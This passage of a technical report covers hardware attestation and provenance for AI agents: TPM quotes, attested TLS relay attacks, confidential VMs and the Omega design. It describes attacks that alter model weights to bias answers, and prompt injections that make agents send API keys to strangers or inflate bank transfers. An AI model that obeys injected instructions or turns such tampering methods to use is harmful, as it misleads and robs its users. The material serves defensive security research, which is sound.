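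Encrypting the agent's work doesn't help with the BMC, because the agent sends it no work. A platform root of trust wired to the BMC can report on it directly. Without one, the auditor can compare the serial number in the BMC's certificate with the operator's inventory, but must trust the operator to keep that inventory honestly.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of how an attacker who controls these lower-level processors could affect an AI model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA, and the researchers used an NVIDIA computing platform. According to Kalaycı's *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (2026), the attacker needs access to the BMC or to a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors, and some security settings must be off. From the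 DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

The researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports another test, in which an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute and that users wouldn't notice it.

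The report calls this problem an "integrity gap" because a component with enough privileges can change the model in host or GPU memory after the usual checks (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). The hash in a provenance chain could therefore be correct even though different weights produced the patch. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes a warning from the report that closely matches the package example: a subtle change could bias a model towards choosing an unsafe dependency or weakening certificate checks.

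Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. In 2025 press releases, Eclypsium advertised monitoring for AI data centres, including servers and GPUs from NVIDIA (Eclypsium, 2025), and announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA announced a security platform meant to protect against hardware attacks and keep AI agents under control. However, Kalaycı reports that two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible.

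NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. This is compatible with Eclypsium's result, since the attack needed some protections to be off, and Eclypsium says how well these protections work depends on how operators configure and use them. The demonstration is good evidence of what an attacker can do on a badly configured server, but not of how many servers are configured that way. Geller also notes that the host is the easiest target, which means many attackers wouldn't need the BMC or the DPU.

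The security settings are therefore as important to the auditor as the firmware hashes. A server with approved firmware on every device could still be open to this attack if its IOMMU was off when the agent requested the patch.

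## Remote attestation and how evidence is checked

An outsider can't read a server's PCRs directly and wouldn't know which values to expect. In remote attestation, the server sends signed evidence of its state, and somebody who knows the right values judges it. Most current work uses the terms defined in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The attester gives evidence, the verifier judges it, and the relying party acts on the judgement.

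### One quote from request to decision

In the package example, the coding agent is about to send its patch to the testing server. The coding agent is the relying party, the testing server is the attester, and an outside service is the verifier.

1. The coding agent gets a nonce from the verifier and sends it to the testing server.
2. The server passes the nonce to its TPM and selects some PCRs. The TPM hashes their values into a single digest, then signs the digest and the nonce with its attestation key. This signed statement is the quote.
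3. The server returns the quote with the PCR values, the event log and the attestation key's certificate.
4. The coding agent forwards all of this to the verifier without interpreting it.
5. The verifier checks the evidence and signs an attestation result.
6. The coding agent compares the result with its own policy, then sends the patch or refuses.

Each of the verifier's checks in step 5 catches a different problem.

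| Check | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| The attestation key's certificates lead to an accepted root, and nobody has revoked them | A program is imitating a TPM, or the key is no longer trustworthy |
| The signature is valid | Someone changed the quote |
| The nonce matches | Someone replayed an old quote |
| The PCR values give the signed digest, and the replayed log gives the PCR values | Someone edited the values or the log |
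| Every log entry has an acceptable reference value | The server ran unapproved or outdated code |

Sokolov tested a shorter version of the protocol with a software TPM. The verifier accepted a valid quote, rejected one with a different model's hash in PCR 3 because the hash didn't match the reference values, and rejected an old quote after sending a new nonce. But this simplified verifier didn't check the manufacturer's certificates, so it accepted a quote even though the TPM was only software. Sokolov acknowledges that the experiment shows the protocol is feasible, not that it secures real hardware.

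Birkholz and colleagues call the sequence above the background-check model, because the relying party asks a third party about the attester, as an employer might about a job applicant. In the alternative passport model, the testing server goes to the verifier first and then shows the signed result to anyone who asks. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026) point out in the draft standard *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI) that background checks can overload the verifier, delay the connection and show private evidence to the relying party. A passport avoids these problems, but the result is older each time the server reuses it. The draft also describes a combination of the two models, in which the server uses its protected key to sign the verifier's result together with a new nonce from the relying party, so that someone who copies the result can't use it without that key.

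### Endorsements and reference values

The verifier needs a reason to believe that the chip protects its keys and reports measurements accurately. An endorsement is a signed statement that it does, usually from the manufacturer. The certificate for a TPM's endorsement key is one example. Birkholz and colleagues say that roots of trust generally need endorsements because nothing produces evidence about them.

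An endorsement that covers a whole product line does little to identify a particular machine. A company may want to allow only the laptops it owns on its network, for instance, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. It can run its own endorser for those laptops or give the verifier a list of their keys. A custody endorsement, which identifies who physically controls a machine, serves a similar purpose.

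The server's manufacturer supplies reference values for the firmware, a Linux distributor supplies them for the kernel, and a software company supplies them for the agent's runtime. These values have to reach the verifier soon after each update, or it will reject good machines. The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a proposed common format for distributing them. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists CoRIM's tenth draft, from March 2026.

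The verifier's policy does not have to require an exact match. It could accept any firmware at or above a minimum version, for example, or any kernel from an approved set. Anyone who can edit the policy or the reference values controls the outcome without touching the server, because they can approve an altered runtime by adding its hash to the reference values.

### Tokens and result tiers

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which the IETF standardised as RFC 9711 in 2025, is a common format for evidence and results. It contains claims, such as a nonce, a device identifier and an expiry time, and is usually signed. TPM quotes have their own older format, but a verifier can read a quote and return its result as an EAT, so the relying party doesn't have to understand every manufacturer's evidence.

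AR4SI proposes a shared scale for results. The verifier can assign a number to each of eight aspects of a machine, including its hardware, configuration, loaded programs and memory protection, and these numbers fall into four tiers.

| Tier | Standard values | Meaning | Possible result for the testing server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0 and 1 | The verifier reaches no conclusion | 1: the evidence has parts the verifier can't evaluate |
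| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The verifier supports this aspect | 3: only approved programs loaded during start-up |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | The verifier has a concern | 32: the programs are genuine, but some have known bugs |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy | 96: memory contains a program known to be unacceptable |

Verifiers can use the remaining negative numbers for non-standard reasons. If several values apply, the verifier reports one from the worst tier. The exact number can matter as well as the tier. For loaded programs, a 3 covers only start-up, while a 2 also covers files and scripts loaded later, which would normally include the agent's runtime.

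A relying party should also check whether the hardware could support a claim. A server with only a TPM doesn't encrypt its running memory, so an affirming value for encrypted memory would be suspicious. AR4SI doesn't require the verifier to prove how it chose a value. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a token that carries the values along with information about the appraisal, so that an auditor can reconstruct the context.

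Both documents were still drafts in 2026. Version 10 of AR4SI was due to expire on 19 November, and version 4 of the token draft on 27 November. IETF drafts last at most six months, so an expiry doesn't necessarily mean that work has stopped. For example, version 9 of AR4SI was listed as expired in February and version 10 followed in May, according to Voit and colleagues' status page.

### Who runs the verifier

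Sokolov argues that attestation differs from self-reporting only when the verifier is independent. If the testing server's operator also runs the verifier, the operator can sign an affirming result for any machine, even one that doesn't exist, and the coding agent will still see a valid signature.

This matters most in a public cloud. Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues (2025) describe confidential computing as a way to protect customers' workloads from the cloud's own administrators. A customer who relies on the cloud company's verifier has to trust those administrators again, at least not to tamper with the verifier.

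The cloud company may also supply the TPM. Virtual machines often have a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates the chip. Using Microsoft Azure as an example, Sardar (2025) asks who owns the seed that produces a virtual TPM's endorsement key and who signs that key. A company that controlled both the seed and the signing could create a second virtual TPM with acceptable certificates and make it report any PCR values.

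Chip makers offer verifiers too. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* describes tests of Intel's and NVIDIA's services on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. With these services, the cloud company no longer judges the evidence, but each chip maker judges evidence from hardware it has endorsed. The customer also has to combine two results, one for the processor and one for the GPU.

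A relying party can instead run its own verifier, using open-source software such as Veraison. Birkholz and colleagues suggest another option, in which the verifier first attests its own software to the relying party. Keeping the original evidence as well as the result helps an auditor, because a second verifier can then repeat most of the checks. The main exception is freshness, since the second verifier didn't issue the nonce.

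### Nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers

Old evidence can have a perfectly valid signature. Birkholz and colleagues compare three ways to detect it.

| Method | How it works | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The verifier or relying party sends a random number, and the attester signs it | An extra exchange of messages, and a record of each nonce | It convinces only someone who knows when the nonce was created |
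| Timestamp | The attester signs the current time | A trustworthy, synchronised clock, which many TEEs lack | A wrong clock can make old evidence look new |
| Epoch identifier | A distributor regularly sends everyone the same new value, and the attester signs the latest one | A distributor that everyone trusts | An attacker who delays the values can make old evidence look fresh |

Epoch identifiers suit large fleets because a verifier with 10,000 servers has to track only a few recent identifiers, instead of 10,000 nonces in each round. Nonces are simpler for a single connection, as long as the parties agree on who checks them. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation* (2026), a draft about certificate requests, allows either the verifier or the certificate authority to create the nonce.

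An auditor who examines a quote later can't tell from the nonce when the TPM signed it. A provenance chain that uses nonces therefore also needs a dated result from the verifier or a record kept by an outside witness.

A nonce also dates only the signature, not the measurements beneath it. If the verifier can trust the attester to report how long it held a measurement before signing, it can calculate an upper limit for the measurement's age when it judges the evidence:

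age ≤ (*t*_judged − *t*_nonce) + (*t*_signed − *t*_measured)

If the verifier issues a nonce at 14:00:00 and checks the quote at 14:00:04, the signature is at most four seconds old, even if the server measured its kernel 90 days before signing.

### From start-up to the action

The relying party may act long after the verifier's decision. Suppose the testing server starts at 08:00 and passes its check at 08:05. An intruder exploits a kernel bug at 11:00, and the coding agent sends its patch at 14:00. The 08:05 result is accurate for the time of the check, but it doesn't describe the server's state when it tests the patch.

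Birkholz and colleagues recommend that the relying party set a maximum age for results and apply it throughout a long connection, not just at the beginning. They concede that the attester's state can still change immediately after it produces evidence. A short limit would force the testing server to send a new quote at 14:00. That quote would reveal a new program that IMA had measured, but not a change made only in memory.

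To handle attacks after start-up, Wisehart relies on endpoint detection software, which watches a running machine for suspicious activity. Attestation can confirm that this software was running when the machine started, but an intruder in the kernel might be able to disable it later.

Continuous attestation repeats the check while the machine runs. Sokolov cites Keylime, an open-source system that regularly compares TPM quotes with reference values. If a server fails the check, Keylime can alert other machines so they stop trusting it. If IMA records an unapproved program between two checks, the second check will reveal it, but by then the program may already have signed a false action record.

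Some newer designs also measure the running system to catch changes in memory. The draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* (MITRE, 2026) covers the running kernel, software behaviour, AI workloads and the connection that carries the evidence. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, released it in July with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary and the University of Kansas. Invary's product, for example, looks for rootkits that hide by altering the kernel's own data. Such a checker needs protection from the kernel it inspects, because an intruder who controls the kernel could otherwise make it report a clean result.

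The framework is an architecture for others to implement, and version 0.9.6 was open for comment until 31 August. Fr0ntierX and Invary sell products in this area, so they have an interest in making continuous checks a requirement. Even so, MITRE's description of continuous attestation as "largely undefined" seems fair, because current practice still depends heavily on start-up measurements.

### Relay and diversion attacks

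All these checks can succeed even if the coding agent is connected to the wrong machine. The quote describes the server that holds the attestation key, but the agent also needs to know that its connection ends inside that server. Attested TLS is meant to ensure this by combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections.

In a relay attack, the connection ends at the attacker's machine, which passes on evidence from a genuine server. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection to a different server that has its own genuine evidence. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine the attacker can physically attack.

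Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, trace diversion to the decision in two attested TLS protocols, including Intel's RA-TLS, to send attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate. The client therefore learns what software the server runs but not which server it is.

As early as 2018, *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* described the relay problem, in which a compromised machine could present another machine's properties as its own. How the relay works depends on how TLS creates a shared secret.

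In a toy version, each side chooses a secret exponent, raises 5 to that power and sends the remainder after dividing by 23. The client chooses 6 and sends 8. The attacker, posing as the testing server, chooses 15 and sends 19. Each side then raises the number it received to its own secret exponent and again takes the remainder after dividing by 23. Both get 2, which they use to encrypt the connection.

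The attacker also connects to the genuine server, which chooses 13 and sends 21. The attacker and the server now share the secret 7. The attacker forwards the client's nonce over this second connection and passes the resulting evidence back to the client. If the evidence covers only the nonce, the client accepts it and encrypts its data for the attacker. If the evidence also covers a hash of the shared secret, the client finds a hash of 7 where it expects a hash of 2 and rejects the evidence.

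Without that protection, the attacker could send back a false test report, and the coding agent would attribute it to the genuine server.

### Seven binding methods

Sardar led a formal analysis of such attacks in 2026. The resulting paper, *Intra-handshake.fail*, by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, was accepted for ESORICS, a European security conference. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) give the technical details in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an IETF draft they submitted as individuals. They used ProVerif, which searches a model of a protocol for sequences of messages that break its security goals.

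Some attestation protocols send evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange in which TLS sets up its keys. None of the seven methods tested for tying that evidence to a connection prevented relay attacks. Four of the methods each included one value in the evidence: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value exported early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three used combinations of these values.

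A complete fix is difficult because the evidence must be created before the keys that protect the application's data exist. Those keys depend on handshake messages that include the evidence, so the evidence can't cover them. Sardar and colleagues conclude that sending evidence during the handshake may never be enough by itself to tie it to the application's data.

An attacker can defeat a nonce alone by forwarding messages, but defeating a check that uses the server's public key also requires the matching private key. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* describes the second kind of attack on Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, which used a temporary TLS key. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, getting the private key requires physical access or an advanced attack that exploits information leaking from the processor.

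An outsider would therefore struggle to exploit this flaw, but a malicious cloud operator might be able to. Sardar and colleagues add that faulty random numbers could let an attacker predict the key without physical access. They mention a fault in some AMD processors as a possible cause but don't show that it broke any attested TLS product.

### Affected systems and responses

A nonce combined with the server's public key appeared in Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, an updated Meta specification and a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the Meta system as Private Processing, which WhatsApp uses.

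In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain that Cocos AI lets several parties compute together inside confidential VMs. Its developers published an advisory in March. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* says version 0.9.0 ties the attestation evidence to a value that TLS exports from the handshake, and calls this the practical "state of the art" for evidence sent during the handshake. The company is also looking at sending evidence after the handshake.

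In August Cocos AI published two more advisories, each with a score of 9.1. One was about evidence that could be matched to the wrong session. The other was about software that could accept AMD evidence with an empty binding field, an implementation mistake that could undermine even a well-designed protocol.

Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast in July. Privasys, another vendor, published seven advisories in September and changed two of its software libraries to perform attestation after the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its project. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

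The draft lists 14 published entries, which cover fewer than 14 separate relay flaws. Three entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw. The entry with the highest score range, 9.0 to 10.0, concerns Contrast's failure to detect some substituted software images, which isn't a relay attack.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines that called confidential computing's trust mechanism broken. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, but it is right on its main point that the researchers broke a way of connecting evidence to TLS, not the hardware or remote attestation itself, though this distinction doesn't help a relying party that has already accepted the wrong machine.

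The IETF's SEAT working group is developing standards for attested TLS. Sardar (2026) says it is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) reports that an IETF area director asked for a thorough study of attestation during the handshake. Some IETF participants later reproduced the results.

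One vulnerable draft was withdrawn on 23 July. A successor changes the binding method and adds a second attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues say that the new binding still doesn't include a shared secret. They also argue that if the later attestation is secure, the earlier one only adds complexity.

### Tying evidence to the connection

If attestation happens after the handshake, the server can include a value from the finished session in its evidence. In the toy example, the client would compare a value derived from 7 with its own value derived from 2. The client has to hold back sensitive data until this check succeeds.

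*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which runs an attestation check alongside an unmodified TLS handshake. The evidence covers the number the server contributed to the key exchange. For example, if the genuine server contributed 21 but an attacker sent the client 19, the evidence would not match what the client received. A client-side gate holds the client's data until the verifier approves the evidence, and drops the data if the check fails.

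Other proposals focus on the machine and its keys. *PRA-TLS* (2026) aims to tie a host's code to its identity, so that TPM evidence from another machine fails the check. Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, recommend better protecting the TLS key with a secure service module, a small component that runs inside a confidential VM with more privileges than the VM's operating system.

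A client can have a secure session with a genuine server that isn't the one it meant to reach, so it also needs evidence of the server's identity. Keeping the usual TLS certificate alongside the attestation evidence helps if the attacker can't obtain the certificate's private key. *TEE Anchor* instead checks that the machine belongs to a trusted organisation whose premises rule out physical attacks. This could stop an attacker from diverting the session to a machine in their own building, but if the organisation is the cloud operator, the package's maintainer still has to trust the operator's word.

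## From the booted machine to the agent's runtime and model

If the testing server passes every check a verifier can make, the verifier knows which firmware and kernel the server started. But 300 agents belonging to different customers might share that server, and its quote is the same for all of them. IMA's log could list the testing agent's program among hundreds of others without showing which one signed record 3.

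The cloud adds two more difficulties. First, the operator controls the hypervisor, and Forough and colleagues note that anyone with that access can read a model's weights and a user's data, whatever the application does to protect them. Computing directly on encrypted data would keep the operator out, but Forough and colleagues put the overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which is far too slow for a large model serving users in real time. Second, the model also runs on a GPU, whose separate memory needs protection too.

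### Confidential VMs

If the testing agent runs in a confidential VM, such as one using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, the maintainer doesn't have to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system or the cloud company's administrators with the contents of memory. The maintainer still has to trust the processor, its firmware and all the software inside the VM. Intel's older SGX protects only selected parts of an application, which leaves less code to trust, but a confidential VM can run an existing agent with little rewriting.

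The processor also produces evidence. On an AMD server, software in the VM requests a report from a security processor on the chip, which signs it. *SoK* (2025), a study of trust relationships in confidential VMs, describes two possible signing keys, both of which lead back to AMD's root key. A report signed with the first key includes an identifier for the individual chip, while one signed with the second includes an identifier for the cloud company. An auditor who wants to know which machine ran the tests should ask for the first kind, since the second may identify only the company.

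The report contains a launch measurement, a hash of what was in the VM's memory when it started. According to *SoK*, this typically covers only the virtual firmware. Two VMs with the same firmware could have the same launch measurement even if one runs the approved runtime and the other runs a program that outputs fake test results.

### A virtual TPM inside the VM

Measured boot can fill this gap if the VM has a virtual TPM that the cloud company can't control. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) puts one inside the VM's encrypted memory. The virtual TPM runs at level 0, the most powerful of SEV-SNP's four privilege levels within a VM, and the ordinary operating system runs at a less powerful one, so neither the host nor an intruder in the VM's own kernel can rewrite the PCRs.

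The processor's launch measurement covers the virtual TPM's code, and the virtual TPM's PCRs cover the software that starts afterwards. A verifier needs a link between the two, or an attacker could combine a processor report from one VM with a TPM quote from another. The code at level 0 can create this link, for example, by requesting a processor report that includes a hash of the virtual TPM's public key.

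This virtual TPM is also ephemeral, meaning it saves nothing when the VM stops. The cloud company therefore never holds a stored TPM state that it could copy or load into the wrong VM. But a secret sealed to this TPM is lost at the next restart, so the VM has to get its disk key from somewhere else, such as a server that first checks the VM's attestation evidence.

### Omega's three privilege levels

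Omega is the fullest published design that combines these pieces for agents. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Omega puts many agents in one confidential VM and uses three of the four privilege levels.

| Level | What runs there | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A small monitor with the virtual TPM | Nothing in the VM is off limits |
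| 1 | The platform: an operating system, storage, GPU access, and an orchestrator that starts agents and checks their actions | The monitor's memory and the PCRs |
| 2 | The agents and the service that runs the model | Levels 0 and 1, one another's memory, and the network except through the platform |

The processor enforces the boundaries between levels. It keeps a table of which levels may access each page of memory, and only the monitor can change the permissions of the levels below it. The boundaries between agents are weaker because all agents run at level 2 and the platform separates them with ordinary page tables.

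Omega's chain of measurements starts before the VM does:

1. The processor measures the monitor as part of the VM's initial memory.
2. The monitor starts, measures the VM's firmware into the virtual TPM and compares the result with a reference value. The reference values are part of the monitor, so the launch measurement covers them too.
3. The firmware loads the platform, which goes through the same measurement and comparison. If either comparison fails, the VM stops booting.
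4. The platform verifies the GPU's evidence and sets up an encrypted SPDM session with it.
5. When a user requests an agent, the platform fetches the agent's code, model and policy from a registry and measures each of them.

The fourth step is necessary because a confidential VM protects only the CPU's memory. In confidential mode, the H100 also protects its own memory and rejects requests from outside the encrypted session, including those from the host.

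### The values bound into the report

On first use, the user sends the platform a nonce *n*. The platform creates a fresh key pair for a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the calculation with exponents and remainders that sets up a shared secret. It then asks the processor for a report. If *L* is the launch measurement, *G* the GPU's report, *P* the new public key, *k* the processor's signing key and H a hash function, the report is, in simplified form:

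*R* = Sign(*k*, *L*, *n*, H(*G*), H(*P*))

The platform returns *R* with *G*, *P* and the virtual TPM's measurements. The nonce guards against replay, and the hash of *G* guards against evidence from another GPU. This is stronger than having a TPM sign whatever hash it receives, because measured code inside the VM chooses the value and then sends its work only to the GPU it has checked. An administrator outside the VM therefore can't supply the hash of a clean GPU in another building.

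The hash of *P* ties the evidence to the connection, so an attacker would have to extract the matching private key from the VM's memory to relay the report successfully.

Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols or attacks on them. Tamarin confirmed that a user who accepts the evidence shares a secret with a genuine Omega instance, and that an accepted result came from a genuine instance. The proofs took about 200 seconds. They assume that the processor's and GPU's attestation works, so they don't cover failures of that hardware.

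### Differential attestation

Omega measures each component once, keeps the results in protected memory, and adds only the new measurements to each later report. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation. Measuring everything again for each action would be slow, and most components haven't changed since the last request.

| Component | When Omega measures it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the processor and GPU evidence | Once per user, before the first request | 8.3 s |
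| Model | When an application first needs it | 15.6 s |
| Agent | When an application first starts | 1.6 s |
| Input and result | Every request | About 0.2 s |

The report for one request contains the stored measurements of the model, any adapters, the agent's code and its policy. It adds new measurements of the input, the user's policy and the result, along with a second nonce. In the package example, this would tie the test report in record 3 to the patched code the testing agent received, the program that ran the tests and the rules it ran under.

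With these timings, attestation for 100 requests would take about 43 minutes if Omega repeated every step. With reuse, it takes about 46 seconds, more than half of it before the first result.

An auditor needs stronger proof of a report's origin than the user does, because the user and the platform share a session key and either could have produced a report protected only by that key. To convince the auditor, the platform has to sign the report with a private key that it never shares and that the processor's evidence ties to the platform.

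Reuse also makes the platform an attractive target. An intruder who took over level 1 after start-up couldn't change the PCRs, but could alter the stored measurements or invent new ones. The platform would then be a signing oracle, signing whatever the intruder supplied, while its boot record showed nothing wrong. The platform is also a sizable component, since the prototype uses Linux for it and Python for the orchestrator. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as its measurement implies once it has passed the check, and they don't try to defend against a later compromise.

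### What Omega costs

The simplest alternative is to give every agent its own confidential VM. In Bodea and colleagues' tests, such a VM took about 18 seconds to boot, and SEV-SNP limits a server to roughly 500 confidential VMs. A service with 10,000 agents would therefore need at least 20 servers, even if most agents were idle. Bodea and colleagues also simulated 10,000 agents handling about a million requests on 64 servers. With one confidential VM per agent, the slowest 1% of requests waited more than 38 seconds to start.

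Omega started a new agent 181 times faster, in about a tenth of a second, and used about a tenth as much memory as separate confidential VMs. Messages between agents arrived three to seven times faster because they went through shared memory.

On a benchmark of web tasks, Omega was on average 7% slower per turn than ordinary VMs and 36% slower than containers, the lightweight packages in which most agents run today, although Bodea and colleagues write that it matches the performance of non-confidential deployments. Running the GPU in confidential mode reduced raw model throughput by less than 3%.

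All these figures also come from an incomplete prototype, which didn't yet separate the three privilege levels and was tested without the measured start-up sequence. Bodea and colleagues estimated how much time the separation would add by timing one switch between levels, which took about 0.01 milliseconds, and multiplying by the number of switches an agent needs. Their estimate of at most 0.03% of an agent's running time seems plausible, but nobody has yet tested whether the isolation holds against a hostile agent.

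### The MCP security benchmark

An attested runtime can still follow malicious instructions in a bug report. Omega addresses this with a policy, a set of rules that the orchestrator checks before forwarding any call to a tool or another agent. The differential report includes the policy's hash, so an auditor can see which rules applied.

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with a modified version of MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol. They wrote five kinds of attack, such as sending API keys to a stranger or buying an item twice, and planted the malicious instructions directly in the model's context. Without a policy, 90% to 100% of the attacks in each category succeeded against GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and none succeeded with a policy in place.

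This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers wrote a policy for each attack after seeing it. In one category, the injected text inflated the amount of a bank transfer, and the defence was to ask the user to confirm, so a user who approves such prompts without reading them would still lose the money.

The policies also didn't fully restore the agent's usefulness. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of requests in normal conditions, 71.2% with the malicious text present and 81% with both the text and the policy. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the figures were 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%. Checking a policy took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's reply.

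A policy could allow the coding agent only one call to the registry's publishing function. That would stop an injected instruction from releasing version 2.4.2, but it wouldn't keep a back door out of the permitted release.

### Flaws in the measured software

Commercial services already use confidential VMs and GPUs to run models, mostly to keep prompts private. Anthropic and Pattern Labs have published a design in which user data is readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. The design could also help protect Anthropic's model weights from theft. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing something similar, and describes what went wrong at two smaller providers.

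A researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. One of the providers found to have been breached was Phala, which runs models only in protected hardware. Its breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among providers, then cut off three of them, apparently including Phala.

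At NEAR AI, the protection was on, but the fault was in software running inside it. The company served its models with SGLang, an open-source program with a control route for updating a model's weights. That route can turn incoming data into running code, so it is meant to require an administrator password, but NEAR had never set one. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker got through NEAR's proxy, reached one of SGLang's administrator routes and ran malicious code.

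The attestation evidence did help outsiders look for such problems. It identified the software precisely enough for teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, to review every version since July. Its reviewers noticed the missing password in August but overlooked both the route that allowed code to be run and the flaw in the proxy. Miller, who has also audited such systems as a volunteer, says no professional had audited this software, apart from one 2025 audit of a shared component.

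A route that updates weights is a particular problem for a provenance chain because the model's hash from start-up may no longer match its weights. The runtime has to block such updates or measure the new weights before using them.

### What "this model ran" has to cover

Record 2 should show which model wrote the patch, but a hash of the main weights file isn't enough. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without the customer noticing, including using a smaller model or coarser number formats, shortening the context, and reusing a cached answer to an earlier request. A useful record needs to rule these out as well as deliberate sabotage.

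| Item to hash | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, in the exact number format used | The provider runs a 4-bit copy under the full model's name |
| Adapters | A small extra file changes the behaviour of approved weights |
| The complete input, including hidden prompts | Somebody adds an instruction to prefer a certain dependency, or drops the older half of the code |
| Sampling settings and random seed | The provider generates many patches and picks the one it wants |
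| Inference software and its configuration | The software ignores everything above |

Adapters are easy to overlook because they are so small. The common type, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged on disk and adds the product of two thin matrices when the model runs:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, *B* and *A* together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many, but they can change every entry of *W*. A hash of *W* is the same whichever adapter the provider loads.

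A provider may want to keep its prompts secret, but anyone can test guesses against a plain hash of a short prompt. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random value to the prompt before hashing, and showing that value only to the auditor.

The random seed affects a language model's output because the model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the runtime then draws one at random. An operator who chooses the seed can try different seeds until the model produces a vulnerable patch. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore derives the seed from a nonce that the client chooses.

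Even with all these hashes, an auditor may not be able to rerun the model and get the same patch. Solberg notes that ordinary inference can give different results depending on the order in which a GPU adds numbers and how many requests it processes together. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits and adds 10, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 10.4 rounds to 10, and adding the second 0.4 gives 10 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 10.8 rounds to 11. In a language model, a difference like this can change one token and with it everything that follows. So the auditor usually can't establish whether the model produced the patch by running it again, and needs evidence from the original run.

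### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Cryptography can supply such evidence without trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights. For each reply, it then generates a proof that those weights produce that reply from the given input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Suppose a provider multiplies two matrices:

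*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [2 0; 1 3], *AB* = [4 6; 10 12]

The provider falsely reports the last entry as 13. The checker picks a random vector *r*, say (1, 5), and computes *Br* = (2, 16) and then *A*(*Br*) = (34, 70). Multiplying the reported answer by *r* gives (34, 75), and the mismatch exposes the error. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes 125 billion individual products, while this check takes 75 million. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks, and the commitment lets the checker work without the weights.

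Producing the proof is the slow part. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one inference with a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof covering 16 tokens with GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, took 104 seconds on ordinary processors.

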